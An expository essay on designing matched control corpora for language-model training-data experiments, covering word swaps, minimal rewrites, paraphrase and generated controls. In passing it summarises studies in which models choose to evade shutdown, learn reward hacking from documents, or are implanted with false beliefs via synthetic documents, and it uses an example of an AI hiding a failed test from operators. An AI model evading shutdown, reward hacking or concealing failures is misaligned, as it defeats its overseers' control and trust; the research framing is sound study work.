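# Counterfactual and synthetic matched controls for training data experiments

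## What a training data experiment needs from its control

A training data experiment measures how one part of a language model's training text affects the model. Researchers choose a slice, the set of training documents they will remove, add or alter. They train one model with the slice and another without it, or with a changed version of it, and compare how the two behave. They are usually interested in a single property of the slice, called the target factor. For example, the target factor might be that the AI characters in a set of stories lie to their operators, or that a set of web pages names Paris as the capital of France. The treatment arm is the training run whose text contains the target factor, and the control arm is the run they compare it with.

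In a drug trial, the control group takes a sugar pill, which looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. Text has no obvious equivalent, because any documents in the control arm also train the model, and leaving them out changes much besides the target factor. Some researchers therefore try to make a matched control, a corpus that resembles the slice in everything except the target factor. They swap words in the slice's documents, paraphrase them, or have a language model write new documents that keep the slice's length, style and structure but drop its key content.

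### Where a slice enters training

Developers train a model in stages, and a slice of data can be added at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of general text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller set of selected documents. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to act as an assistant, mostly through example conversations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows. Anthropic describes training its Claude models on synthetic documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, then fine-tuning them on good answers to difficult questions, and then using reinforcement learning.

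Both arms have to go through identical later stages, because a small amount of later training data can outweigh much more early data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter and ignore profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which charter and profit favoured the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%.

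### Removing, adding and rewriting

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried both removal and addition on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a blocklist to remove text about AI, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining data, and resampled the remaining documents to keep the total at 500 billion tokens. In test scenarios that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or evading shutdown, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

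So text about AI, taken as a whole, seems to push this model toward misaligned choices, but it is much less clear which feature of the text is responsible. The blocklist caught general discussion of AI as well as science fiction about evil machines, so the two runs differed in topics, vocabulary and style. They also differed in repetition, since about 46.5 billion of the filtered model's tokens were repeats. Vocabulary alone may matter. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models trained on documents chosen by a lexical measure scored three to four percentage points higher on benchmarks than models trained on a random selection, although choosing documents by their words also partly selects for subject.

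Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of new documents to the 500-billion-token corpus. Documents about AIs behaving well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and documents about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%. The models given either set of documents also trained for longer than the model given neither, and on text from a different source, since six language models wrote the added documents and the rest of the corpus came from the web.

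Keeping the rest of the training data the same removes some of these differences. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorization, inserts extra documents into the standard training sequence and keeps its order and content otherwise nearly the same. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) goes back to a saved checkpoint of a partly trained model, changes a few tokens in the relevant documents of the next batch or replaces those documents entirely, and repeats only that stretch of training. Any edit that separates "Paris" from "France" can be used to test whether a model knows France's capital because the two words appear together. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour after such an edit does not mean the edited property is the sole cause.

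Few real corpora contain billions of tokens about well-behaved AIs, so most added slices are synthetic, meaning that a language model (the generator) writes them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. It starts from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where some claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The generator proposes kinds of document that such a world would contain (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for individual documents of each kind. It then writes the documents, criticises them and revises them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one context yielded 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and 1 to 10 documents per idea, for a total of 33,000 to 330,000 documents. *Shallow Beliefs*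 (2026) reports about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, from a similar pipeline. Researchers commonly mix in an equal amount of ordinary web text, partly because a model trained without it tends to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

### Splitting the raw difference

The easiest comparison, with the model before any added training, can be badly misleading. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025) continued the training of four models on Twitter posts, with junk in one arm and better posts in the other, at matched token counts. Both arms then had a short round of instruction tuning. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a risk score of 61.4 on AdvBench, which measures how readily a model goes along with harmful instructions. Its score rose to 84.4 after training on posts that another language model had classed as junk, and to 83.8 after training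 on posts that the same classifier had rated as high quality. The arms differed by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the rise came from something they shared, perhaps the tweet format, the extra training or the instruction tuning.

With a second definition of junk, Xing and colleagues found a far larger gap between the arms, 88.8 against 68. But the junk posts were short and very popular (under 30 tokens, with a popularity count above 500), while the control posts were long and had no engagement, so the gap can only be attributed to length and popularity together.

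Some notation helps to keep track of this. Write the measured behaviour as Y(f, s, g, q), where f is the target factor (1 if present, 0 if absent), s is the slice's topic and style, g is its author or generator, and q is its quantity. Take each Y as an average over repeated runs, so that chance differences between runs drop out. With the subscript 1 for the treatment arm and 0 for the control arm, the raw difference splits as follows:

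Y(1, s₁, g₁, q₁) − Y(0, s₀, g₀, q₀) =

- [Y(1, s₁, g₁, q₁) − Y(0, s₁, g₁, q₁)], the effect of the target factor
- plus [Y(0, s₁, g₁, q₁) − Y(0, s₀, g₁, q₁)], the effect of topic and style
- plus [Y(0, s₀, g₁, q₁) − Y(0, s₀, g₀, q₁)], the effect of the author
- plus [Y(0, s₀, g₀, q₁) − Y(0, s₀, g₀, q₀)], the effect of quantity

This is only bookkeeping: every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Its use is to show what a control has to do. If the control arm has the same s, g and q as the treatment arm, the last three brackets are zero and the raw difference equals the effect of f. (When the control has no slice at all, q₀ is zero and the last bracket measures what happens when a model trains on any extra text.)

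**All the numbers in this example are invented.** The slice is a set of generated news articles in which AI systems deceive their operators, and Y is the percentage of test questions on which the trained model picks a deceptive answer.

| Text added to training | Y (invented) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | |
| Human-written web text, same number of tokens | 23 | quantity, +3 |
| Generated text on ordinary subjects | 25 | author, +2 |
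| Generated news articles about AI, no deception | 30 | topic and style, +5 |
| Generated news articles about AI that deceives | 34 | target factor, +4 |

Comparing the last row with the first gives an effect of 14 points, and using ordinary web text as the control reduces it to 11. Only the comparison with the fourth row isolates the effect of deception, which is 4 points.

The split also depends on the order of the steps if the factors interact. Suppose human journalists had written both kinds of AI article, and Y had risen from 28 without deception to 36 with it. The effect of the target factor would then be 8 points with human authors and 4 with the generator, and both figures would be correct. An experiment on generated text measures the effect of f in generated text, so applying the result to human-written text requires assuming that the effect is the same there.

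Even a very large difference between conditions does not show which property of the training data caused it. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that a model whose continued pretraining included 3% synthetic documents scored 0.994 on a test of exact generation, compared with 0.013 for continued pretraining without them. The paper cautions that its conditions differ in several ways at once, so the result cannot be attributed to any one property of the synthetic documents.

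### Why one property of a text rarely changes alone

The fourth row of the table assumes that somebody can write the same articles without the deception. Social scientists faced this problem well before AI researchers did, because they often show people texts to measure how some feature of the text affects them. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Fong and Grimmer call such a feature a latent treatment. Researchers can manipulate it only by changing the text, which may also change other things. Fong and Grimmer write a reader's response as Y(Z, B), where Z is the feature under study and B is everything else in the text that affects the response. In the notation above, f is Z, and s and g are part of B.

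Their stylised example concerns negative campaign advertisements and voter turnout. Besides being negative or not, an advertisement may or may not focus on policy. The invented turnout rates are:

| | No policy focus | Policy focus |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 40% | 50% |
| Negative | 35% | 39% |

Half of all the advertisements focus on policy, so the true average effect of negativity is −8 points, halfway between −5 and −11. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is therefore 36% among people who saw a negative advertisement and 46.7% among the rest, a gap of 10.7 points. Randomly assigning advertisements to people does not fix this, because the imbalance is in the advertisements. Similarly, starting both arms of a training experiment from identical weights makes the models comparable but does not reduce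 the differences between the corpora.

Fong and Grimmer show that the difference in means recovers the true effect if Z and B are independent across the texts, or if B has no effect on the outcome. Neither condition is easy to meet. In a real study they describe, the treatment text made an ethnic appeal to voters and the control text asked people to recycle. Only the treatment text urged people to vote and mentioned the month of the election, so no analysis could separate the effect of the ethnic appeal from that of the reminder. Often the link between features comes from the language itself. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of angry reviews and profanity.

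Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to use many texts per condition. For a survey about support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of the passage on American commitments. When they later suspected that the mention of dates was influencing people, they could measure and adjust for it, and the estimate barely moved (from 5.23 to 4.74 points in the first run of the survey). Training experiments already use thousands of documents, but a model trains on the whole corpus and yields one set of results, whereas each survey respondent reads one text and gives one answer. Two training runs give too few results to adjust for such a difference by regression, so most of the matching has to happen before training.

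A text can also change readers' beliefs about things it doesn't mention. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a fictional country that was building nuclear weapons. Half the descriptions said it was a democracy, and half said it was not. The descriptions were otherwise identical in the basic version, yet people who read "democracy" also thought the country was richer, more likely to be majority Christian and white, and more likely to be an American ally. All ten background beliefs the researchers asked about shifted. The experiment lacked what they call information equivalence, the condition that two versions of a text leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the factor under study. The main result still held, since people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the survey.

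Language models plausibly have the same habit, since they learn from which things occur together. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on documents with a false claim later used it in estimates several steps removed from anything the documents discussed. A one-word edit may therefore change what a model learns well beyond that word.

Spelling out the background only partly fixed this problem. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances and trade, beliefs about those came closer together, but beliefs about religion and oil stayed far apart. Adding more detail eventually makes the scenarios implausible. Matched documents have the same limit, since a court report without the crime is hardly a court report. Some features that accompany the target factor also arguably belong to it. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the harsh tone of a negative advertisement,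 because the tone is part of what makes it negative. The researcher likewise has to decide whether the ominous tone of a story about a deceptive AI belongs to f or to s, ideally before anyone builds the control.

### The kinds of control

The available controls hold different parts of Y(f, s, g, q) fixed. Edited documents change only the words that carry the target factor, such as "he" and "she", and keep nearly all of the original text. Paraphrase controls keep a text's meaning but replace its wording, and they also hold the generator fixed if both arms go through the same paraphraser. Ordinary text, such as the unrelated documents that Baines and colleagues used in equal quantity, matches q and little else. Opposite-message documents, such as those Tice and colleagues used about good and bad AIs, can match closely in topic, generator and quantity, but they may push behaviour the other way,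 so the gap between the arms can combine two effects. Documents can shift behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring can raise or lower that behaviour. Generated neutral documents keep the slice's form and leave out the target factor. For example, in *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated one corpus from Claude's constitution and another, by a nearly identical process, from a handbook on careful work with no content about values. In principle, this kind of control comes closest to the missing term Y(0, s₁, g₁, q₁), provided that the generator leaves the same artifacts in both corpora.

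## Editing existing documents with word swaps and minimal rewrites

A researcher can turn an existing slice into its own control by editing it. Changing "his" to "her" in "the surgeon finished his shift", for example, alters the surgeon's gender but not the topic or the author. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation, since many add the edited copies to the originals to make a model less biased. In a training experiment, the edited copies have to replace the originals. Adding them would double the slice and repeat almost every sentence, so the two arms would also differ in quantity and repetition.

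### Swapping gender, step by step

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) give an unusually explicit procedure in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They choose an attribute (gender, race or age) and list its possible values, which for gender are man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified. They then search each passage for words on a list of demographic terms, which includes pronouns, first names and nouns such as "lady". They pair each word they find with each possible new value and pick one pair at random, such as "lady" and "man". A rewriting model changes that word and every other word that refers to the same person. The new passage replaces the old one, so the corpus stays the same size, and the researchers train a model on the result.

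The choice of words to swap determines what the experiment measures. Qian and colleagues left out words like "surgeon" and "pink", which have only a statistical link with gender, because they wanted to break those links. Swapping "surgeon" with "nurse" as well as the gendered words would preserve the stereotype and change only how often each version of it occurs. First names are a borderline case because their link with gender is also statistical, but Qian and colleagues included them.

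Keeping the grammar correct is difficult because the right replacement for a pronoun can depend on its role in the sentence. "His" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". Nadkarni and colleagues used a dependency parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, to tell the two cases apart. In the other direction, "her" can become either "him" or "his". Qian and colleagues tried two rule-based tools on a sentence about a woman who bent over "to kiss her friends cheek". One produced "kiss him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. Simple word lists are also unreliable for "black" and "white", which often just describe an object's colour.

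Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages by hand, which produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts. They then trained a 406-million-parameter model on these pairs to do the same. On held-out passages, the model's output differed from the human version by 5.2 word changes, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based tools.

A model that rewrites whole passages can change more than the attribute, however. One of their examples comes from a novel typed entirely in lower case, whose narrator is about to turn eleven and can rival "most boys my age". With a young adult as the target, the rewriting model made the narrator twenty and changed "boys" to "men", which seems right. It also capitalised "I" and "March" and removed a stray space before a comma. In another passage, "sympathised" became "sympathized". These are off-target changes, and if only the control arm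 goes through the rewriter, that arm will have tidier typing and more American spelling as well as different people in it. (Putting both arms through the same model is one way to even this out.)

Swaps can also make true sentences false. One edit turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor, who never existed. In the original, social convention required Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother. The edited version applies the same convention to an unmarried young man, so it is also wrong about Victorian society. Qian and colleagues accept such errors for research on fairness but warn against using the method on data for detecting misinformation. In a training experiment, the errors are a second difference between the arms, which is probably harmless if they affect a few sentences in a large corpus, but much less so if the slice consists of biographies.

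### What models learned from swapped text

Qian and colleagues used their rewriter to edit the training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained FairBERTa, a model with the same architecture, on the edited copy. They trained both FairBERTa and its control for a 16-gigabyte version of the experiment. For a 160-gigabyte version they used the published RoBERTa as the control, which leaves more room for differences in how the two models were trained. One of their tests, HolisticBias, measures how often a model assigns significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in how they describe a person, so lower scores are better.

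| HolisticBias score (%) | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |

The gender scores improved most, and the age score got worse with the larger corpus. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference for stereotyped sentences, the 16-gigabyte FairBERTa did much worse than RoBERTa on age (63.2% against 50.6%) and about the same on gender. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because English can express it in so many ways. For example, "I was born 25 years ago" contains no word that would be on a list of age terms. I find this plausible, but the rewriter also had more training data on gender, since 70% of the crowdworkers' rewrites concerned gender and under 15% concerned age.

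Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, edited only the last part of the training text. They took four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of the total) before the end of training, and retrained from there on the same text in the same order, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried editing the last 21% of the training text.

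They then gave each model sentences from WinoBias, which each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which of two pronouns fitted one of the occupations. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The score fell at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. The models lost little of their general language ability.

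However, a swap in one direction makes feminine pronouns more common everywhere, as well as weakening the link between "mechanic" and "he". A model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of each gender and look unbiased. The general shift toward feminine pronouns may account for part of the drop in the largest model's score, but it can't explain all of it, because that score fell below 0.5.

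### Rewriting History

Nadkarni and colleagues edited only the documents they thought were connected to particular test questions. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a model family with public training data and checkpoints. For their main experiment, they needed facts that a model had learned at a known time. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, got it right at that one, and kept getting it right until step 10,000 (for the smaller model) or 30,000 (for the larger).

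They then searched the training text just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both terms of the fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They replaced those documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training text. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals. They then repeated 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

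Replacing the documents that mention both terms (0.5 to 4.7% of the total) lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but it was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than a model would get by always giving the most common answer. So most of the learning seems to have come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier text or from connections across several documents. When the researchers replaced every document that mentions either term (17.3 to 43.7% of the total), the models did not learn the facts at all. Moving documents that mention both terms to an earlier point in training raised accuracy on facts that the model had originally learned later.

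Replacing up to 43.7% of the documents could have damaged the model in general, so Nadkarni and colleagues also tested it on all the facts they had not targeted. Accuracy on those facts barely changed, which rules out general damage but is weaker evidence against narrower losses. For example, documents that mention France also contain most of what a model could learn about French rivers and presidents, and the untargeted facts might not cover those topics.

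A supplementary experiment came closer to a matched control by replacing the original documents with ones that expressed the same kind of relation but did not contain the particular pair of terms. For Paris and France, a suitable replacement would be a document about another country and its capital. The effect was about as large as with random unrelated documents, which suggests that it came from removing the pair rather than from losing text about capitals in general.

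### Noise, and documents that only look relevant

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a training run on identical data from an identical starting point and still got different models. They attributed this to the way training is spread over many processors, and they ran each condition three or five times. The variation is large enough to mislead. In another experiment, they used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, again choosing questions the model had just learned, so the original run had answered all of them correctly. Repeat runs on the unedited data averaged only 78 to 90% accuracy.

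This is because the original run got some of the chosen questions right partly by luck. For example, after the researchers replaced the most relevant documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was 65.3%. That was almost 35 points lower than in the original run, but only 12.7 points lower than the 78.0% average of repeat runs on unedited text.

Finding the right documents was also difficult. For the multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues searched by shared keywords and by similarity between numerical representations of the texts. They later had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents their various methods found. Depending on the dataset and method, only 9.8 to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question. An experiment that replaces the wrong documents tends to underestimate the effect of the right ones, because the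 control arm still contains some of the target factor.

### How small is a small edit?

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off between small and large changes. Changing a few tokens tests a precise hypothesis but may have no measurable effect. Replacing many documents is more likely to change the model's behaviour, but it also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects, so the cause is harder to identify.

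Their pronoun experiment is on the small side of this trade-off. They looked for WinoBias sentence pairs where the model identified the right occupation when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong one when it did not. Then they found the training documents that mention those occupations and changed the pronouns to feminine for stereotypically male occupations and to masculine for stereotypically female ones. Bias fell in both directions and in both models, and it fell more in the smaller one.

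This is better evidence than the Pythia result in one respect. Biderman and colleagues had their models choose a pronoun, so a general preference for "her" could affect the answer directly. Nadkarni and colleagues had theirs choose which occupation a given pronoun refers to, and a general preference for "her" favours neither occupation. However, they did not check that the pronouns they swapped referred to the occupation, so in a document about a male plumber and his brother, the swap would have changed the pronouns for both men.

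The paper reports how much each kind of edit changed the training text. The last column below is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the token frequencies before and after the edit. It measures how far the two frequency distributions lie from their average, and is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no tokens.

| Edit | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
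| Replace documents with both terms | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | 0.003–0.017 |
| Replace documents with either term | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | 0.047–0.096 |
| Swap pronouns near chosen occupations | 4.5–12.1% | 0.4–0.7% | 0.006–0.021 |

Swapping pronouns changed under 1% of the tokens, yet in one case it shifted token frequencies more (0.021) than replacing 8.5% of the tokens did (0.017). The replaced documents contained roughly the same common words as their replacements, whereas every pronoun swap changed the counts of the same few words in the same direction. So a small edit can still change the corpus systematically. Making the opposite swap in documents that don't mention the occupation would probably correct for this, because it would keep the total number of each pronoun constant and change only which occupations they appear with.

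### Scrambling a rare construction

Edits to word order avoid this problem because they keep every word. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied English phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article goes with a plural noun. They trained small models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words. The construction occurred 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of utterances.

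In one arm of the experiment, all utterances containing the construction were removed and others were repeated until the number of tokens matched the original corpus. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above all four faulty versions of it, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The score for each phrase discounted how common its words were in the training corpus, so a change in word frequencies alone could not produce a difference. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%.

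In other arms, the researchers kept the words but scrambled their order, producing "a five beautiful days" or "five beautiful a days". Models trained on the second order learned it poorly, passing 37% of the tests on it even though they had seen it many times. They passed about 43% of the tests on the normal order, which they had never seen. The 43% is slightly lower than the 47% after simple removal, perhaps because the models learned something from the scrambled phrases.

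The models must have learned the construction from other parts of the corpus, so Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates by removing them too. Removing phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go" made the models worse at the construction, since these also treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing an equally large random portion of the corpus did not have the same effect.

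In a final check by hand, their search for the construction had caught 17 of 18 examples. To test whether missed examples could explain the result, they planted 300 examples of a scrambled order in the corpus, more than the number of real examples they thought they could have missed. Adding these made almost no difference.

The 47% matters most for anyone building a control, because Misra and Mahowald removed practically every instance of the target factor and the models still learned a good deal of it from related text. Likewise, editing the deception out of a slice of stories about AI leaves all the other text about deception in the corpus. The comparison therefore measures what the deception in that slice adds to a model that also learns about deception from the rest of the corpus.

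### Minimal rewrites of labelled text

Many properties of a text do not depend only on particular words or word order. Researchers who train classifiers have tried to change such properties by rewriting as little of the text as possible. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik and colleagues had editors do this by hand. One of their tasks was natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Editors revised one of the two sentences so that the correct answer changed. For instance, if the premise is "a man is playing the guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "a man is performing", replacing "playing the guitar" with "sleeping" changes the answer.

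A model trained on 8,300 original examples scored 77.8% on original test examples and 55.4% on revised ones. A model trained on the same number of examples, most of them revisions, scored 73.5% on the original test examples and 67.1% on the revised ones. Even a model trained on 500,000 original examples scored only 64.3% on the revised test set. The revisions seem to have removed a shortcut. A model that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not do the task properly, still scored 69% on the original data. After training on originals and revisions together, its score fell to 44%.

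Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples helped models no more than a similar number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made them less robust to difficult test cases. Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), traced the problem to editors changing only some of the features relevant to the label. For example, an editor making a positive film review negative may replace "wonderful" with "dreadful" but leave in a remark that the audience applauded.

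If editors miss some of the praise in the control arm's reviews, f is not really 0, and the comparison underestimates the effect of praise on a model. It also measures only the effect of the features that editors notice, which may be a biased sample of the ways people express approval.

These classifier studies need to be read with some care because they judge edits by whether they improve accuracy, which a good control need not do. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately allowed larger and looser edits and got more varied text, which in some settings trained sentiment classifiers better than careful human edits did. Such loose edits would be a defect in a control, since each additional change is another possible explanation for a difference between the arms.

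### When a model does the editing

Editing by hand is slow, so researchers soon gave the job to language models. In *People Make Better Edits* (2023), Sen and colleagues found that human edits were better than model edits as training data for detecting harmful language. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found that the quality of the edits depended on how well the editing model could do the task itself. GPT-3.5 classified sentiment with up to about 93% accuracy, and its edited examples raised the accuracy of small classifiers by about 11 points. On a hard dataset for identifying relations between people, places and organisations, GPT-3.5 scored 22%, and its edits lowered the small models' scores by 4 points.

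Some failures were subtle. In a sentence about a flight and an airport, GPT-3.5 made a good minimal edit by changing "departs from" to "arrives at", but then labelled the relation backwards, as if the flight were the destination. Current models are far better at such tasks, so the 2023 numbers are mainly of historical interest. The underlying point probably still holds, because an editor that can't tell which words express a property can't reliably remove it.

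Newer studies still find mixed results. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that model-written edits generally made classifiers more robust on one multilingual benchmark, while augmentation across languages generally made them less robust. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a plainly prompted model lowered accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks, by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only edits from a model trained to produce them helped on both. *iFlip* (2026) improves edits by giving the editing model repeated feedback, but it describes a trade-off in which edits that change the label more reliably inevitably change more of the text. Nadkarni and colleagues describe much the same trade-off for whole corpora.

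Replacing text wholesale can have a strong effect where removing it has almost none. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest estimated influence. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on four models. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers with refusals made the models decline more often, while replacing the answers with ones that encourage a direct response made the models decline less often.

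Luo and colleagues replaced entire answers with text from a pool of templates, so the new examples taught the model the opposite lesson instead of leaving out the old one. The result therefore does not show that editing is simply a more sensitive method than deletion. Deletion measures what the original examples contributed, while replacement measures how far new answers in the same places can move the model.

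### Telling the editor what to leave alone

An instruction to change one property must also cover the properties connected with it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, base such instructions on a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. The researcher draws the diagram, then tells the editing model to hold confounders fixed and leave mediators and colliders free to change. Confounders are features that influence both the property under study and the outcome. Mediators are features through which the property affects the outcome, and colliders are features that both the property and the outcome influence.

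One example is the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If service is the property under study, a correct edit gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". An edit that also drops the decor changes a property that should have stayed fixed. If the original review had ended with "so we left no tip", the missing tip would be a consequence of the rude service. An editor told to change only the waiter's behavior would keep that ending, and the edited review would then say that the diners left no tip because the waiter was friendly.

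Researchers can let mediators vary to measure a property's total effect, including everything that follows from it, or hold them fixed to measure only its direct effect. In the earlier story about a deceptive AI, the ominous tone is a mediator if it is there because the AI is deceptive. A researcher who wants the total effect should then let the tone change when the deception is removed, and one who wants the direct effect should keep it. Keeping it may produce a strange story in which the characters fear an AI that has done nothing wrong.

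Gat and colleagues measured how much their edits changed the predictions of trained classifiers, and compared this with the change from a human-written edit of the same review. Averaged over several measures, the error was 0.32 for edits by a model given only instructions and 0.28 for edits by a small model trained on human edits. The best method of finding a similar existing review had an error of 0.52. This is some reason to prefer an edited document to a similar existing one as a control. The evidence is indirect, because a classifier that reads one review may not react to small flaws that a model would learn from if they recurred in thousands of training documents.

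*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The editing model must change only the chosen property, keeping even awkward phrasing, but may declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, seeing only the original, the rewrite and the target. If a rewrite fails, Claude Opus corrects it once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.

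The rule about awkward phrasing addresses the kind of tidying that Qian and colleagues' rewriter did. Discarding failures, however, leaves only the documents in which the property was easy to isolate, so the experiment no longer measures the effect of the whole slice. The researcher also has to drop the originals of the discarded documents from the treatment arm, or the arms will contain different sets of documents.

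### Local and diffuse properties

Editing works best when a property is expressed in a few identifiable words and little else in the document depends on them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* used mathematics problems in which the property was an opinion stated in its own sentence, so the researchers could remove or replace it exactly, without a judge. Word order in a fixed construction is nearly as easy to edit. Gender in English is a little harder, because pronouns have to agree with each other and with the names, and some sentences are true only of a woman or only of a man. Age is harder still, as the FairBERTa results suggest.

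Before training anything, one could check how local a property is by giving the same documents to several editors and comparing their changes. Qian and colleagues report about 95% token-level agreement between their crowdworkers. But these edits leave most tokens unchanged, so even editors who disagreed about every change would agree on most of the text. Agreement on the changed words alone would be more informative.

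Deception in a news article is a very diffuse property. Suppose an article reports that an AI system hid a failed test from its operators. Deleting the sentence about the hidden test leaves the headline, the engineer who says she felt betrayed, and the paragraph on the company's new monitoring rules. If the editing model removes those too, only a few lines about a company that tests software remain. If it replaces them with something that fits an honest AI, most of the article is new text written by the editing model. The control arm then differs from the treatment arm in authorship as well as deception, and editing was supposed to avoid that difference in authorship.

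## Putting both corpora through the same paraphraser

One way to even out authorship between the two arms is to have the same model rewrite both corpora. If the model corrects typos and overuses certain words, it should do so in both arms, so those traits should no longer distinguish them. In the notation of the first section, g becomes the same in both.

### Rewriting a text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers is unreliable, because long answers may also be better in other ways. A language model told to lengthen each answer and "change nothing else" does, in practice, change other things. RATE therefore has the model rewrite each answer and then rewrite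 the result to undo the change. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

Write R(y) for the score of an answer y, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that has the attribute (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0). For an answer that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that originally lacks it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

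The overall estimate is the average of δ over all answers.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be about zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great to see some" and also corrected all the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It was" but kept the correct spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

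Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also found unintended changes in ordinary text. When GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reversed it back, the scores did not return to their original distribution.

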